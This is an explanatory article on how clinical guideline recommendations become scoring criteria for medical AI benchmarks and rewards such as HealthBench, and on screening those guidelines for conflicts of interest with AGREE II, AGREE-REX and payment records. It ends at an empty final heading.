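# Screening Clinical Guidelines for Conflicts of Interest Before Turning Them into AI Scoring Criteria

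## How a clinical recommendation becomes a scoring rule for an AI model

Developers test medical AI models, and increasingly train them, with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points, and a grader (usually another AI model) decides whether an answer meets each one. Many criteria repeat advice from clinical practice guidelines, in which professional societies, government bodies and other groups recommend how to diagnose, prevent or treat a condition. Guideline writers sometimes have a stake in what they recommend. If that stake influences a recommendation that later becomes a criterion, the model may learn the recommendation as medical fact. Source screening means checking a guideline, or one recommendation in it, for conflicts of interest before turning it into a criterion.

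### Guidelines and the interests behind them

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe clinical guidelines as consensus statements that typically take years to write and sometimes run to hundreds of pages, with diagnostic criteria, ways of sorting patients by risk, and decision trees for treatment. A rubric uses a much smaller part, the individual recommendation, which is one statement about what clinicians should or should not do for a defined group of patients. A typical recommendation, from the 2018 cholesterol guideline of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, is that it is reasonable to start a statin in certain adults aged 40 or over if a heart scan gives a coronary calcium score of at least 100, or a score in the top quarter for people like them.

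A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or intellectual interest that could sway a person's or organisation's judgement about a recommendation. Imagine a panel, not the real one of 2018, debating that calcium-score advice. One cardiologist receives consulting fees from a company that sells cholesterol drugs. A radiologist takes no company money, but her specialty earns a fee for every scan, so advice to scan more people would raise her income and her colleagues'. Another member has spent twenty years arguing in print for the calcium score and would find it hard to vote against it, which is an intellectual conflict. The organisation behind the panel can have interests too. A medical society may depend on drug and device companies to fund its annual congress. A government that appoints a panel may be able to dismiss members or shelve advice that it finds expensive or embarrassing.

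A recommendation can be right despite a conflict of interest. The cardiologist may favour the drug because it works. But a reader cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether this is the reason, and a criterion usually omits the funding statement and disclosures that accompanied the recommendation.

### From criterion to score

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his calcium score is 140 and asks what he should do. The rubric and the two answers below are invented.

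| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises him to discuss a statin with his doctor | +8 | met | not met |
| Asks about chest pain or breathlessness | +5 | not met | not met |
| Explains in plain words what the score measures | +4 | met | met |
| Asks about current medicines and past side effects | +3 | met | met |
| Tells him to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor | −6 | not met | not met |

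Answer A earns 15 of a possible 20 points and scores 0.75, while Answer B earns 7 and scores 0.35. The whole difference comes from the line about the statin.

This is the arithmetic of HealthBench, the benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025 and probably the best-known medical rubric set. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. That comes to about ten criteria per conversation. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation in two stages. For conversation *i*, let *w* be the points of each criterion (between −10 and +10, never zero), and let *z* be 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Then

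$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

In words: points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the total of the positive points. A criterion with negative points describes something bad, so "meeting" it costs points, and a single answer can score below zero. An answer that did nothing except tell the man to stop his medicine would score −6/20, or −0.30. The benchmark result is the average of these scores over all conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1:

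$$S = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)\right)$$

HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion separately and returns true or false depending on whether the answer contains what the criterion describes. It does not evaluate whether the criterion is good medicine.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies now report HealthBench scores in the documents that accompany new models. It also reports that the top five of 20 models were statistically tied on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627. Because the gap is only 0.017, a few slanted criteria can affect the ranking. If a criterion with as much weight as the statin one above appeared in one of every twenty conversations and a model always failed it, the model's average would drop by 0.02, enough to move it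 from first to last among the five.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later benchmark for clinicians' own questions, adjusts scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) states that the score falls by 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000 and rises by the same amount for each character short of it. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,400 characters, which lowered its score by roughly 7 points out of 100. The correction is a sensible defence against padding, but a model that hedges by reporting what several guideline bodies advise also loses points for the added length when the rubric rewards the advice of only one.

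### The same score as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the answers that earned higher numbers. With a rubric reward, the number is the rubric score. Typically, the model writes several answers to one question, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If answers A and B were in the same batch, the algorithm would push the model towards A. It would use only their scores, 0.75 and 0.35, with no access to the statin trials or the names of the panel members. Over thousands of questions, the model learns to recommend statins in such cases.

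Turning a benchmark into a training signal takes little work. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) packages 30 medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, in a format that comes with reward functions and runs in several common training frameworks. It labels those with separate training and test questions as suitable for training. Rubrics can also define what counts as a better answer before reinforcement learning starts. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of good and bad answers to find out which base models (models that have learned from large collections of text but not yet how to follow instructions) would respond best to further training. To produce the good answers, one model revised its answer until another confirmed that it met every criterion, with about 12 criteria per question on the hard subset of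 HealthBench.

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how readily rubric content moves into answers, even without training. A small model answered 254 HealthBench questions. A larger model compared each answer with the physicians' rubric and listed edits, and the small model made only those edits. Scores rose from 58.9% to 74.1%, compared with a rise from 59.0% to 64.4% when the model criticised its own answers without a rubric. A large gain was likely because the judge used the same physician criteria that had guided the edits. But rubric training is circular in the same way, since the same criteria are used to steer the model and to measure its improvement.

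### Clinicians who write with guidelines in mind

Guideline content reaches a rubric by two routes, and the older one relies on clinicians' knowledge and judgment. For HealthBench, physicians write criteria for each conversation and decide how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025), a competing benchmark, objects that this leaves no formal link between a criterion and the quality of the evidence for it.

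HealthBench Professional works the same way, with physician-developed rubrics for 525 cases. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built it, also asked physicians to answer every case, with cases matched to their specialty, unlimited time and web access. The best AI system outscored them. That result is only as meaningful as the criteria, so it is worth knowing where they come from.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark from Alibaba, contains 2,500 cases, each with exactly 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. Physicians wrote the case-specific criteria using the scenario, guidelines and local practice. Many specify drugs and doses, laboratory thresholds or guideline citations. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of those that passed an initial screening, checking among other things that the material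 agreed with Chinese and international guidelines. The benchmark therefore treats agreement with guidelines as a mark of quality, but neither of its two final quality-control stages evaluates the guidelines themselves.

No rubric dataset appears to report that its makers rated their source guidelines with a quality instrument, or looked up payments to guideline panel members, before writing criteria. This is understandable when physicians write the rubrics, because they are supposed to be the safeguard and don't keep a list of sources for what they already know.

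### Software that writes criteria from retrieved documents

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers have begun to automate the writing of scoring criteria. Chen and colleagues' system uses one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a series of prompts. The model first turns the user's question into three to five web searches, limited to a fixed list of sites. It condenses the top five results into a block of evidence and splits that block into single factual statements. Separately, it infers from the conversation what the user needs, such as a reassuring tone or a question about missing medical history. It then drafts criteria from the factual statements and the user's needs, and gives each criterion a weight between −10 and +10. Finally, it checks the draft against the factual statements, adds what is missing and deletes what the statements do not support. The process takes six calls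 to the model and about 43 seconds per question.

Chen and colleagues do list their sources. For guidelines and public health, they use the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the World Health Organization, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the Merck Manuals. Drug information comes from Drugs.com and the British National Formulary, patient education from the Mayo Clinic, the Cleveland Clinic and the NHS, and research papers from PubMed. Chen and colleagues say they chose these sources for clinical reliability and to reduce fabricated content. They don't include conflicts of interest among their criteria. The list puts the Merck Manuals, which a drug company publishes, in the same category as NICE. PubMed indexes journals, including those in which specialty societies publish their guidelines, so the list excludes health blogs but hardly any guideline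 panels. One prompt tells the model to "check for conflicts", but this refers to factual disagreements between the retrieved texts.

The last check cannot make up for this, because it compares the draft with statements from the same documents. If a retrieved page contains a slanted recommendation, the check will confirm a criterion that matches it, and may add one if the draft has none.

Criteria written this way also differ from what physicians write. The generated rubrics covered 50% of the requirements in HealthBench's physician rubrics, and only 29% of the generated requirements had a counterpart there. Some of the rest may be sensible additions, but others look like text carried over from the source. One sample criterion, for a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who asks how many years they can expect to live, gives 5 points for acknowledging that cardiovascular disease is a major cause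 of death and disability in both women and men. That reads like the opening of a public-health web page, and a physician seems unlikely to require it in an answer to that question.

The link to the source is also lost. The system attaches a web address to each piece of evidence it extracts, but the finished rubric consists only of a criterion, a quality axis and a weight.

### How much of a clinician's rubric matches a guideline

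If physicians wrote criteria mostly from their own experience, the choice of guideline would matter only for the automated route. Kaul and Khurshid tested whether they do, using HealthBench Professional. From its 1,135 criteria, about two per case, they used a language model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to remove those with no clinical content, and checked the selection by hand. For each of the remaining 985, the same model searched agentically for a verbatim supporting passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document.

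| Finding | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the document supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The document has nothing on the matter | 67 | 6.8% |
| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical (formatting, asking for context) | 150 | – |

After inspecting the results by hand, Kaul and Khurshid assumed an error rate of at most 3% and put their claim at 86%.

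A match shows only that the criterion and the document agree. The physician may have looked up the guideline, learned it in training years ago, or reached the same view from the same trials without thinking of the guideline. The panel's judgement, along with whatever swayed it, passes into the rubric only in the first two cases. Many criteria must also be common medical knowledge that any competent document would support. The audit did not cover who wrote the documents or who paid the writers, so nobody knows how many of the 881 rest on a panel with conflicts.

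Still, where a document took a position on the subject of a criterion, the physicians agreed with it 881 times out of 909 (97%) and contradicted it 28 times. If they had been screening guideline advice as they wrote, they would probably have disagreed more often. The 28 contradictions may be exactly the cases where a guideline was bad and a physician noticed, but the published counts are not enough to tell.

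Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts defer to documents more in an abstract grading task than when treating patients. They cite large studies in which real care followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. The comparison is loose, since a doctor who agrees with a guideline may still not follow it because of time or cost. ClinConsensus provides limited support for their suspicion. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of its cases, other physicians found that the answers met on average only 10 of the 30 criteria. Brevity surely explains part of the gap, since few doctors write thirty points' worth of advice, but the result also suggests that physicians hold a model to a fuller, more textbook standard than their own answers meet.

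So having a physician write the rubric is a weak filter on guideline advice, and retrieval software filters it even less. Whoever chooses which guidelines a rubric may draw on also decides much of what the model will recommend.

There are five views on how to make that decision. Some would rate the whole guideline with AGREE II, a 23-item instrument for judging how well a panel developed and reported its guideline. Others would check the panel members' financial ties against disclosures and public payment records. A simpler policy is to prefer bodies that limit industry involvement, such as the US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades preventive services, and Cochrane, which publishes reviews of evidence. A fourth approach, used in *GAPS*, is to judge each criterion by the strength of its supporting evidence, regardless of who wrote the guideline. Kaul and Khurshid doubt that guidelines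 should be the standard and would rather judge medical AI by real patients' outcomes.

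## Scoring the guideline document with AGREE II

AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation, second version) suits people who build rubrics because it requires only the published guideline and any supporting material posted with it. Rubric builders usually have no minutes of the guideline panel's meetings, don't know its members and often have no medical training. An appraiser rates each of the tool's 23 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

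There is a good case for starting with AGREE II. The instrument and its manual are free to download, so a reader who doubts a score can repeat the appraisal and compare. Many researchers already know it. AGREE Enterprise's *AGREE History* (2013), a web page updated since, lists more than 30,000 registered users on the organization's scoring platform. AGREE II also detects faults that a check for financial conflicts would miss. A panel with no industry ties can still skip the literature search, overlook side effects or fail to ask patients what they want, and a criterion copied from its guideline could mislead a model as badly as one copied from a guideline written by paid consultants.

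Scoring guidelines before turning them into rules is not new. RAYUS Radiology's *Abdomen Guidelines Mean AGREE II Scores 2021* (2021) lists the scores of seven guidelines, which the American imaging company compiled for its work on appropriate use criteria. These criteria are short statements of when a scan is warranted, and they resemble rubric criteria in that someone later judges a clinician's decision against them. The company makes money from scans, so it has a financial interest in the criteria, but publishing the scores at least lets outsiders check part of the reasoning.

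### The 23 items

The items fall into six domains.

| Domain | Items | What appraisers rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and purpose | 1–3 | The guideline's aims, its health questions and the patients it covers |
| 2. Stakeholder involvement | 4–6 | Which professions sat on the panel, whether it sought patients' views, who should use the guideline |
| 3. Rigour of development | 7–14 | The search for evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, the link from evidence to recommendation, outside review, plans for updating |
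| 4. Clarity of presentation | 15–17 | Whether recommendations are specific and easy to find, and whether the alternatives appear |
| 5. Applicability | 18–21 | Obstacles to use, practical tools, costs, measures for auditing care |
| 6. Editorial independence | 22–23 | The funder's influence and panel members' competing interests |

The AGREE Next Steps Consortium's manual, *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II* (2009), defines the ends of the scale by the quality of reporting. A 1 means the guideline contains nothing relevant to the item or reports it very poorly, and a 7 means the reporting is exceptional and meets every criterion the manual lists for that item. For scores from 2 to 6, appraisers use their judgement and give more points as the guideline meets more of the criteria. The manual doesn't describe what a 3 or a 5 looks like for any item.

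Editorial independence, the domain that matters most for conflicts of interest, has only two items. Item 22 reads: "The views of the funding body have not influenced the content of the guideline." Appraisers look for the funder's name (or a statement that there was no funding) and for a statement that the funder did not influence the content. Item 23 reads: "Competing interests of guideline development group members have been recorded and addressed." Following the manual, appraisers check which types of interest the panel considered, how it asked members about them, what they declared, and how those interests affected the process and the recommendations. They should also consider what the panel did to limit that influence.

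The AGREE II items are old compared with AI benchmarks. According to the AGREE Enterprise website in July 2026, they had not changed since 2010. Updates in 2013 and 2017 added training resources and information about scoring thresholds.

### From ratings to a percentage

Each domain gets its own score:

$$\text{domain score} = \frac{\text{obtained} - \text{minimum possible}}{\text{maximum possible} - \text{minimum possible}} \times 100\%$$

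Suppose two appraisers rate a guideline's editorial independence. One gives 6 for item 22 and 5 for item 23, and the other gives 5 and 4. Their ratings total 20. The lowest possible total is 4 (four 1s) and the highest is 28 (four 7s), so the score is (20 − 4) ÷ (28 − 4), which is 16 ÷ 24, or 67%. The formula subtracts the minimum because ratings start at 1. Otherwise, a guideline rated all 1s would score 4 ÷ 28, or 14%, instead of zero.

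The percentage can hide the weakness that matters most in a conflict screen, poor handling of members' interests. If both appraisers give 7 for the funding statement and 3 for the handling of members' interests, the total is again 20 and the score is again 67%. If they give 7 and 1, because the guideline has a model funding statement but doesn't mention its members' interests, it still scores 50%. Rubric builders screening for conflicts should therefore keep the ratings of items 22 and 23 as well as the domain score.

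The Consortium recommends at least two appraisers for each guideline, and preferably four, because more raters make the result more reliable. Under the methods AGREE Enterprise describes, appraisers can either combine their separate ratings or discuss the items until they reach a consensus. Each appraiser first reads the whole guideline and looks for any separate technical report, methods manual or policy statement. This is slow for a guideline of several hundred pages, and the work grows with every guideline that a rubric dataset draws on.

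### Where to draw the line

The Consortium set no minimum scores for AGREE II, so rubric builders have to choose their own when deciding which guidelines are good enough for their purposes. The AGREE Enterprise's *AGREE II FAQ* explains that the importance of each domain depends on the user's needs, and it advises against combining the six domains into one number. Instead, appraisers finish by rating the guideline's overall quality from 1 to 7 and saying whether they would recommend it for use ("yes", "yes, with modifications" or "no"). They should consider the 23 items when making these two judgements, but should not calculate either one from them.

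In practice many people calculate it anyway. Siering, Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of current guideline appraisals performed with the Appraisal of Guidelines*, found that a third of AGREE II users apply a cut-off for guideline quality. The variety is considerable. Mc Allister, Florez and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing guideline quality through country-wide and regional quality assessment of CPGs*, went through 57 studies that had appraised the guidelines of a country or region. In 24 of them, the researchers had altered the overall assessment, in 12 different ways. Three alterations were the most common:

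- averaging the six domain scores, which AGREE Enterprise advises against;
- requiring more than 60% for rigour of development;
- recommending a guideline if most domains score above 60%, recommending it with modifications if most fall between 30% and 60%, and rejecting it if most fall below 30%.

All three scoring methods can approve a guideline despite conflicts of interest. The rule about rigour ignores editorial independence. Under the sliding scale, a guideline could score zero on that domain and still be recommended if most of the other domains scored above 60%. Averaging the six domain scores gives editorial independence only a sixth of the weight.

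Some appraisers do not use a cutoff score. For the review *Treatment Guidelines for PTSD* (2021), three reviewers scored each guideline separately and then agreed on the final scores. They based their recommendation on whether the guideline did reasonably well across all domains, was readable and usable, and had current content. This is closer to what the Consortium intended, but such an overall judgement is also a poor guide to conflicts of interest.

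*Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2017) collected published appraisals that included all six domain scores and at least one overall judgement, then used regression to estimate how much each domain counted when the others stayed the same. For 719 guidelines with a usable rating of overall quality, a score 10 percentage points higher for rigour went with a rating 3 points higher on what works out as a 100-point scale. The same increase in editorial independence went with a rating about 0.65 points higher. On those figures, a guideline that fell from a perfect score to zero on editorial independence would lose only about 6.5 points from its overall rating.

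Appraisers' recommendations for use depended even less on editorial independence. Among 761 guidelines, 10 extra points for rigour almost tripled the odds of a "yes" over a "no". Ten extra points for editorial independence raised them by only 3%, with an uncertainty range from a 9% fall to a 17% rise, so it may have no effect. Editorial independence covers two of the 23 items, so giving it little weight is fair when judging overall quality. But a rubric builder who keeps only the guidelines that appraisers recommend has hardly screened for conflicts of interest.

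### What guidelines usually score

The obvious remedy is to set a separate minimum score for editorial independence. Typical scores then matter, because a high minimum may leave few guidelines eligible. Mc Allister and colleagues' 57 studies covered 2,918 guidelines. Florez, Brouwers and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines*, scored a sample from an American guideline database, mostly written in the United States or Britain. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Machine*, examined guidelines and expert consensus documents on day surgery. *Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community* (2012) covers HIV, malaria, pre-eclampsia, childhood diarrhoea and hypertension.

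| Appraisal | Guidelines | Editorial independence |
|---|---|---|
| Mc Allister and colleagues | 2,918 from around the world | 46.3% in the best-scoring region |
| Florez and colleagues | 161, published 2013–2015 | mean 57.4%, range 0–100% |
| Wan and colleagues | 54 on day surgery, published since 2000 | mean 26.4% |
| *Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community* | 7 to 11 for each of five diseases | median 0%, range 0–50% |

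Florez, an author of the 2023 review, declared in it that he leads the AGREE collaboration. That role gives him some interest in the instrument but no obvious reason to want low scores.

A minimum score of 60%, the threshold appraisers most often use for other domains, would reject the typical guideline in every row of the table. That may be acceptable for a benchmark about one well-studied disease, but a dataset as broad as HealthBench would have many questions for which no guideline passed. Scores in the sample of 161 also vary more for editorial independence than for any other domain (a standard deviation of 24.9 points, against 12.3 for clarity), so the domain does distinguish between guidelines, although this variation doesn't show what the differences reflect.

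### "Recorded and addressed"

In one hypothetical case, nine of a panel's twelve members consult for companies that sell the drugs under discussion. The guideline names the medical society that funded the work and states that the society had no say in the content. It also lists every fee, describes the form on which members declared them, and reports that the chair reminded everyone of these interests before each vote. Two appraisers might well each give 7 for item 22 and 5 for item 23, for a domain score of 83%. In a second case, a health ministry appoints a panel whose members have no ties to any company, but the guideline omits the funding statement and declarations by oversight. The instructions call for a 1 on both items, so the domain score is 0%.

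The Southern African guidelines may partly illustrate this. Appraisers found them well laid out, with a median of 83% for clarity of presentation, but the median for editorial independence was zero, meaning that at least half received the lowest possible rating. Guidelines with no statements about funding or interests would be expected to score this way whether or not their panels had interests to declare. For the day-surgery guidelines, Wan and colleagues also applied RIGHT, a checklist of what guidelines ought to report. Its section on funding and interests averaged 24.5%, close to the 26.4% for editorial independence. The similar averages are consistent with the AGREE II score mostly reflecting the quality of reporting, though they don't prove that both tools measured the same thing.

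Defenders of AGREE II can reply that full disclosure alone should no longer earn a 7. In the original 2003 version, appraisers rated only whether conflicts of interest "have been recorded", but the revision added "and addressed". The panel must explain how the interests affected its work, and appraisers should ask what it did about them. A strict appraiser would say that a reminder before the vote does not address the conflicts, and would give the panel with nine consultants a lower score.

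This is a real improvement, and a rubric builder could reasonably tell appraisers to read the word strictly. But the item sets no limit on how many members may have ties, and the manual doesn't specify whether a reminder counts, or how many points it is worth compared with barring conflicted members from voting. Two appraisers may therefore give the same document a 5 and a 2. Appraisers also depend on the panel's own account, so if a member leaves out a consulting fee, the document won't show it. Only payment records can show whether the scores reflect actual payments. Item 22 is weaker still, because a panel can meet all of its requirements with a single sentence.

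The AGREE II manual covers intellectual conflicts in less depth than financial ones. Its one example of a competing interest is a panel member whose research on the topic is funded by a drug company. Under Item 23, appraisers check which types of interest the panel considered, so they could take off points if the panel asked only about money. The imaginary panel member who had spent twenty years arguing for the calcium score might still go unmentioned.

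### Rating the recommendations themselves

AGREE II scores a whole guideline, while a rubric criterion usually repeats one recommendation, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the recommendation is valid. The Consortium states that AGREE II assesses the rigour of the method and not the clinical validity of the recommendations. *Development and Validation of a Tool to Assess the Quality* (Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues, 2020) cites an evaluation of five guidelines on muscle and joint problems that scored highly, for example above 80% for rigour. The people who assessed the content found that these guidelines left out common clinical situations and included recommendations of doubtful validity.

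Brouwers and colleagues designed AGREE-REX (for "Recommendation Excellence") to fill this gap. It has nine items, also scored on a 7-point scale, and users can apply it to a single recommendation or a group of them. The items cover the evidence, whether the recommendation suits the intended clinicians and patients, the values of four groups of people, the purpose of the recommendation, and how easily clinicians could adopt it locally. Item 7 is the most relevant to conflicts of interest because it covers the values of the people who wrote the guideline. Appraisers check whether the guideline clearly describes panel members' preferences and how these affected the way they weighed benefits against harms. This comes closer to assessing intellectual conflict than anything in AGREE II, although appraisers still rely on what the panel chose to report.

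To test a draft of AGREE-REX, 322 guideline developers, researchers and users from around the world appraised the same 161 guidelines that Florez and colleagues describe, with two people appraising each guideline. Two staff members also scored the guidelines with AGREE II. The correlation between the overall AGREE-REX score and the AGREE II score for editorial independence was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and could be due to chance. For rigour of development, the correlation was 0.27. A rubric builder can therefore infer very little from a good editorial independence score about whether appraisers will find the recommendations sound and usable. The two tools were designed to measure different things, and with correlations this low, one cannot replace the other.

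Government-supported organisations averaged 5.02 out of 7 on the draft, and professional societies averaged 3.89. The gap is suggestive, but several items give higher scores for covering policy, costs and local resources, which a public body has more reason to discuss than a society of specialists.

Low reliability is a serious weakness of AGREE-REX. With two appraisers, the estimated reliability was 0.47, which means less than half the variation in scores came from real differences between guidelines. It rose to 0.64 with four appraisers and 0.69 with five. These figures are for the 11-item draft. Brouwers and colleagues then cut it to nine items, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources to repeat the tests on the final version.

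Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues cite a review that had counted 40 guideline appraisal tools by 2013. The Global Rating Scale is a short form of AGREE for people with little time. NEATS, which came from the American database that supplied the 161 guidelines, measures how closely a guideline follows the Institute of Medicine's standards for trustworthy guidelines. A rubric builder could choose any of these for convenience, but a tool that relies on the guideline for its evidence will have the same trouble detecting undeclared interests.

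### Setting a rule for a rubric

RAYUS Radiology's seven guidelines show how much the choice of threshold can matter. The table numbers them in the company's order and shows the results of applying three possible rules to the published scores.

| Guideline | Rigour | Editorial independence | Rigour at least 60% | And independence at least 60% | And independence at least 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
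| 1 | 67% | 33% | use | reject | reject |
| 2 | 66% | 63% | use | use | reject |
| 3 | 74% | 79% | use | use | use |
| 4 | 58% | 54% | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | 92% | 75% | use | use | use |
| 6 | 67% | 79% | use | use | use |
| 7 | 73% | 67% | use | use | reject |

Six guidelines pass the rule about rigour, including guideline 1, which scores 33% for editorial independence. Requiring at least 60% for independence removes guideline 1, and requiring at least 70% leaves only three of the seven guidelines. Nothing in AGREE II favours 60% over 70%. The scores are also less precise than they look. With two appraisers, lowering one rating by one point reduces the independence score by about 4 percentage points, which is enough to put guideline 2 below 60%.

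A more sensible rule would use the item ratings. A rubric builder might have two trained appraisers score each source separately and discuss any item on which they differ by two points or more, as the AGREE team did for the 161 guidelines. The builder could then accept a guideline if it scores at least 60% for rigour and averages at least 4, the middle of the scale, on item 23. If a guideline scores close to either threshold, the builder could add two more appraisers to reach the four that the Consortium prefers. These thresholds are a judgement, and another builder could defend different ones, but the builder should set them before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, the team may be tempted to adjust them until a favourite guideline passes.

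The rule has to treat missing declarations differently from unmanaged conflicts. If a guideline gets a 1 on item 23 because it has no declarations, the builder has learned nothing about the panel and should record its interests as unknown. A 2 given because most members declared fees and the panel did nothing about them is a reason to distrust the guideline. The two ratings are only one point apart, and a domain score would hide the difference between them.

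AGREE-REX takes too much work, and is too unreliable with two raters, to apply to every line of a rubric. It may be worth using on the few criteria that carry the most points, such as the one in the invented rubric that gives 8 points for discussing a statin, because bias in those criteria does the most damage.

The 2013 edition of the AGREE II manual permits use for education, quality assurance and critical appraisal of guidelines, but forbids commercial use. Screening a rubric's sources is critical appraisal, but a company that does it to train a product would be wise to ask the copyright holder first.

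## Checking the guideline panel's financial ties

AGREE II appraisers depend on what a panel chose to publish about itself. Payment registers are a second source, with information that comes from drug and device companies. In the United States, these companies must report what they pay physicians and some other clinicians, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. A rubric builder can look up a panel member there whether or not the guideline mentions any payment.

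*Ensuring the integrity of clinical practice guidelines* (Lenzer, Hoffman and colleagues, BMJ, 2013) argues for looking at the people who reviewed a guideline's science, because most readers have neither the time nor the expertise to redo the review and so end up trusting the reviewers. The paper is responding to some critics of conflict rules, who hold that readers should judge a guideline by its science, whoever reviewed it. Its argument applies even more to rubric builders, who may draw on hundreds of guidelines in fields they don't know.

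Lenzer and colleagues also think money deserves more attention than other sources of bias. Experts' personal opinions usually differ, so they don't all bias a mixed panel in the same direction, while company money almost always biases experts towards the company's product. Two members with fees from rival firms may disagree about which drug is better, but both have a reason to prefer some drug to none.

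The chair matters most, because chairs often choose or approve the other members. A chair with company ties can fill a panel with people who already favour a treatment, which Lenzer and colleagues call panel stacking. If those people have never taken a fee, a payment search would flag only the chair. Lenzer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 71% of committee chairs had financial conflicts.

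### Standards for panels

The usual standard is the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). Under it, candidates should declare their interests in writing before joining the panel, including planned work and income from treatments the guideline covers. Members should sell investments in companies the recommendations could affect, and should not take part in those companies' marketing or serve on their advisory boards.

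The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, published nine principles in 2015. The American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015) lists the main ones. Lenzer and colleagues list eight "red flags" that should make readers sceptical. The three sets of rules differ most on who may sit on the panel and who may vote.

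| | Institute of Medicine | Guidelines International Network | Lenzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair with a conflict | Not allowed | Only if a co-chair without one leads the panel | Red flag |
| Members with a conflict | A minority, if the panel cannot work without them | Avoid if possible; nobody who decides on a recommendation may have a direct financial conflict | Red flag if several members have one |
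| Experts with ties | Advise and review drafts, generally not as members | May discuss individual topics, with a balance of opinion | Advise on content, but do not write the guideline |

The minority rule can be read in two ways. Lenzer and colleagues apply it only to clinicians who earn their living from the treatments under review, such as a heart surgeon assessing heart surgery, and would keep people with company ties off the panel. Murayama and Senoo (2024), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments to authors of neurology clinical practice guidelines in Japan*, take it to mean that most members should have no financial conflicts. The wording fits the second reading better, since it mentions such clinicians only as an example, but a rubric builder should say which reading applies.

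Four of the red flags have nothing to do with members' own finances: signs of stacking, little or no involvement by an expert in evaluating evidence, no outside review, and no patients or other non-physicians on the panel. Two more concern the sponsor, for example when it is a professional society with substantial industry funding. Lenzer and colleagues admit that their ranking of the flags is partly subjective and that no evidence supports precise rules for panels. Lenzer also picked the members of their own group for their known concerns about biased guidelines, which looks a little like stacking. The BMJ later published a correction, also titled *Ensuring the integrity of clinical practice guidelines* (2014), because Hoffman had not declared that he consulted on lawsuits over doctors' failure to give clot-dissolving drugs for stroke. The article had criticised guidelines that promote one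 of those drugs. Hoffman gave the fees to charity. These problems don't make the red flags wrong, but they show how easily people who care about disclosure can overlook an interest of their own.

The most useful document for finding the relevant information is the reporting checklist in *Reporting Conflicts of Interest and Funding in Healthcare Guidelines* (Xun, Estill and colleagues, 2024). It extends RIGHT, the checklist that Wan and colleagues applied to day-surgery guidelines. The extension has 27 items, 18 on contributors' interests and nine on funding. They include whether the organisation searched public databases before choosing members, how it verified their declarations, which interests it judged to be conflicts, and whether it excluded or restricted anyone. Sixteen items concern general policy and may appear only in the organisation's handbook, so a rubric builder should look there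 before concluding that a guideline omits them. Like AGREE II, the checklist sets no limit on how many members may have conflicts.

### Guideline developers on the 2011 rules

The Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, has not updated its standards. Wolfkiel, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) surveyed American guideline developers from 2021 to the end of 2022 about whether it should, and reported the results in *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines*. Only two of the 22 people who answered a general questionnaire thought the guideline standards met current and future needs.

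A second group of 25 reviewed each standard and viewed the rules on conflicts more favorably. Nineteen thought the rule on disclosing conflicts within the panel was still valid and would remain so. Eighteen thought the same of the rule on declaring conflicts before selection, and 16 of the rule on selling investments. Sixteen also supported the standard covering chairs and the minority of members with conflicts, while four wanted it reassessed immediately. In comments on the standards in general, respondents complained of cost and rigidity, and one asked for more guidance on non-financial interests.

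The samples are tiny. The respondents mostly work for the organisations that the rules restrict, so their support for the rules is more persuasive than their complaints about cost. Wang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Correspondence on "Needs Assessment for Updating Institute of Medicine Standards"*, agree that the standards need revision but point out that the survey offers no concrete plan for revising them. For now, a rubric builder can reasonably use the 2011 rules and add something on non-financial interests.

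### Running the check

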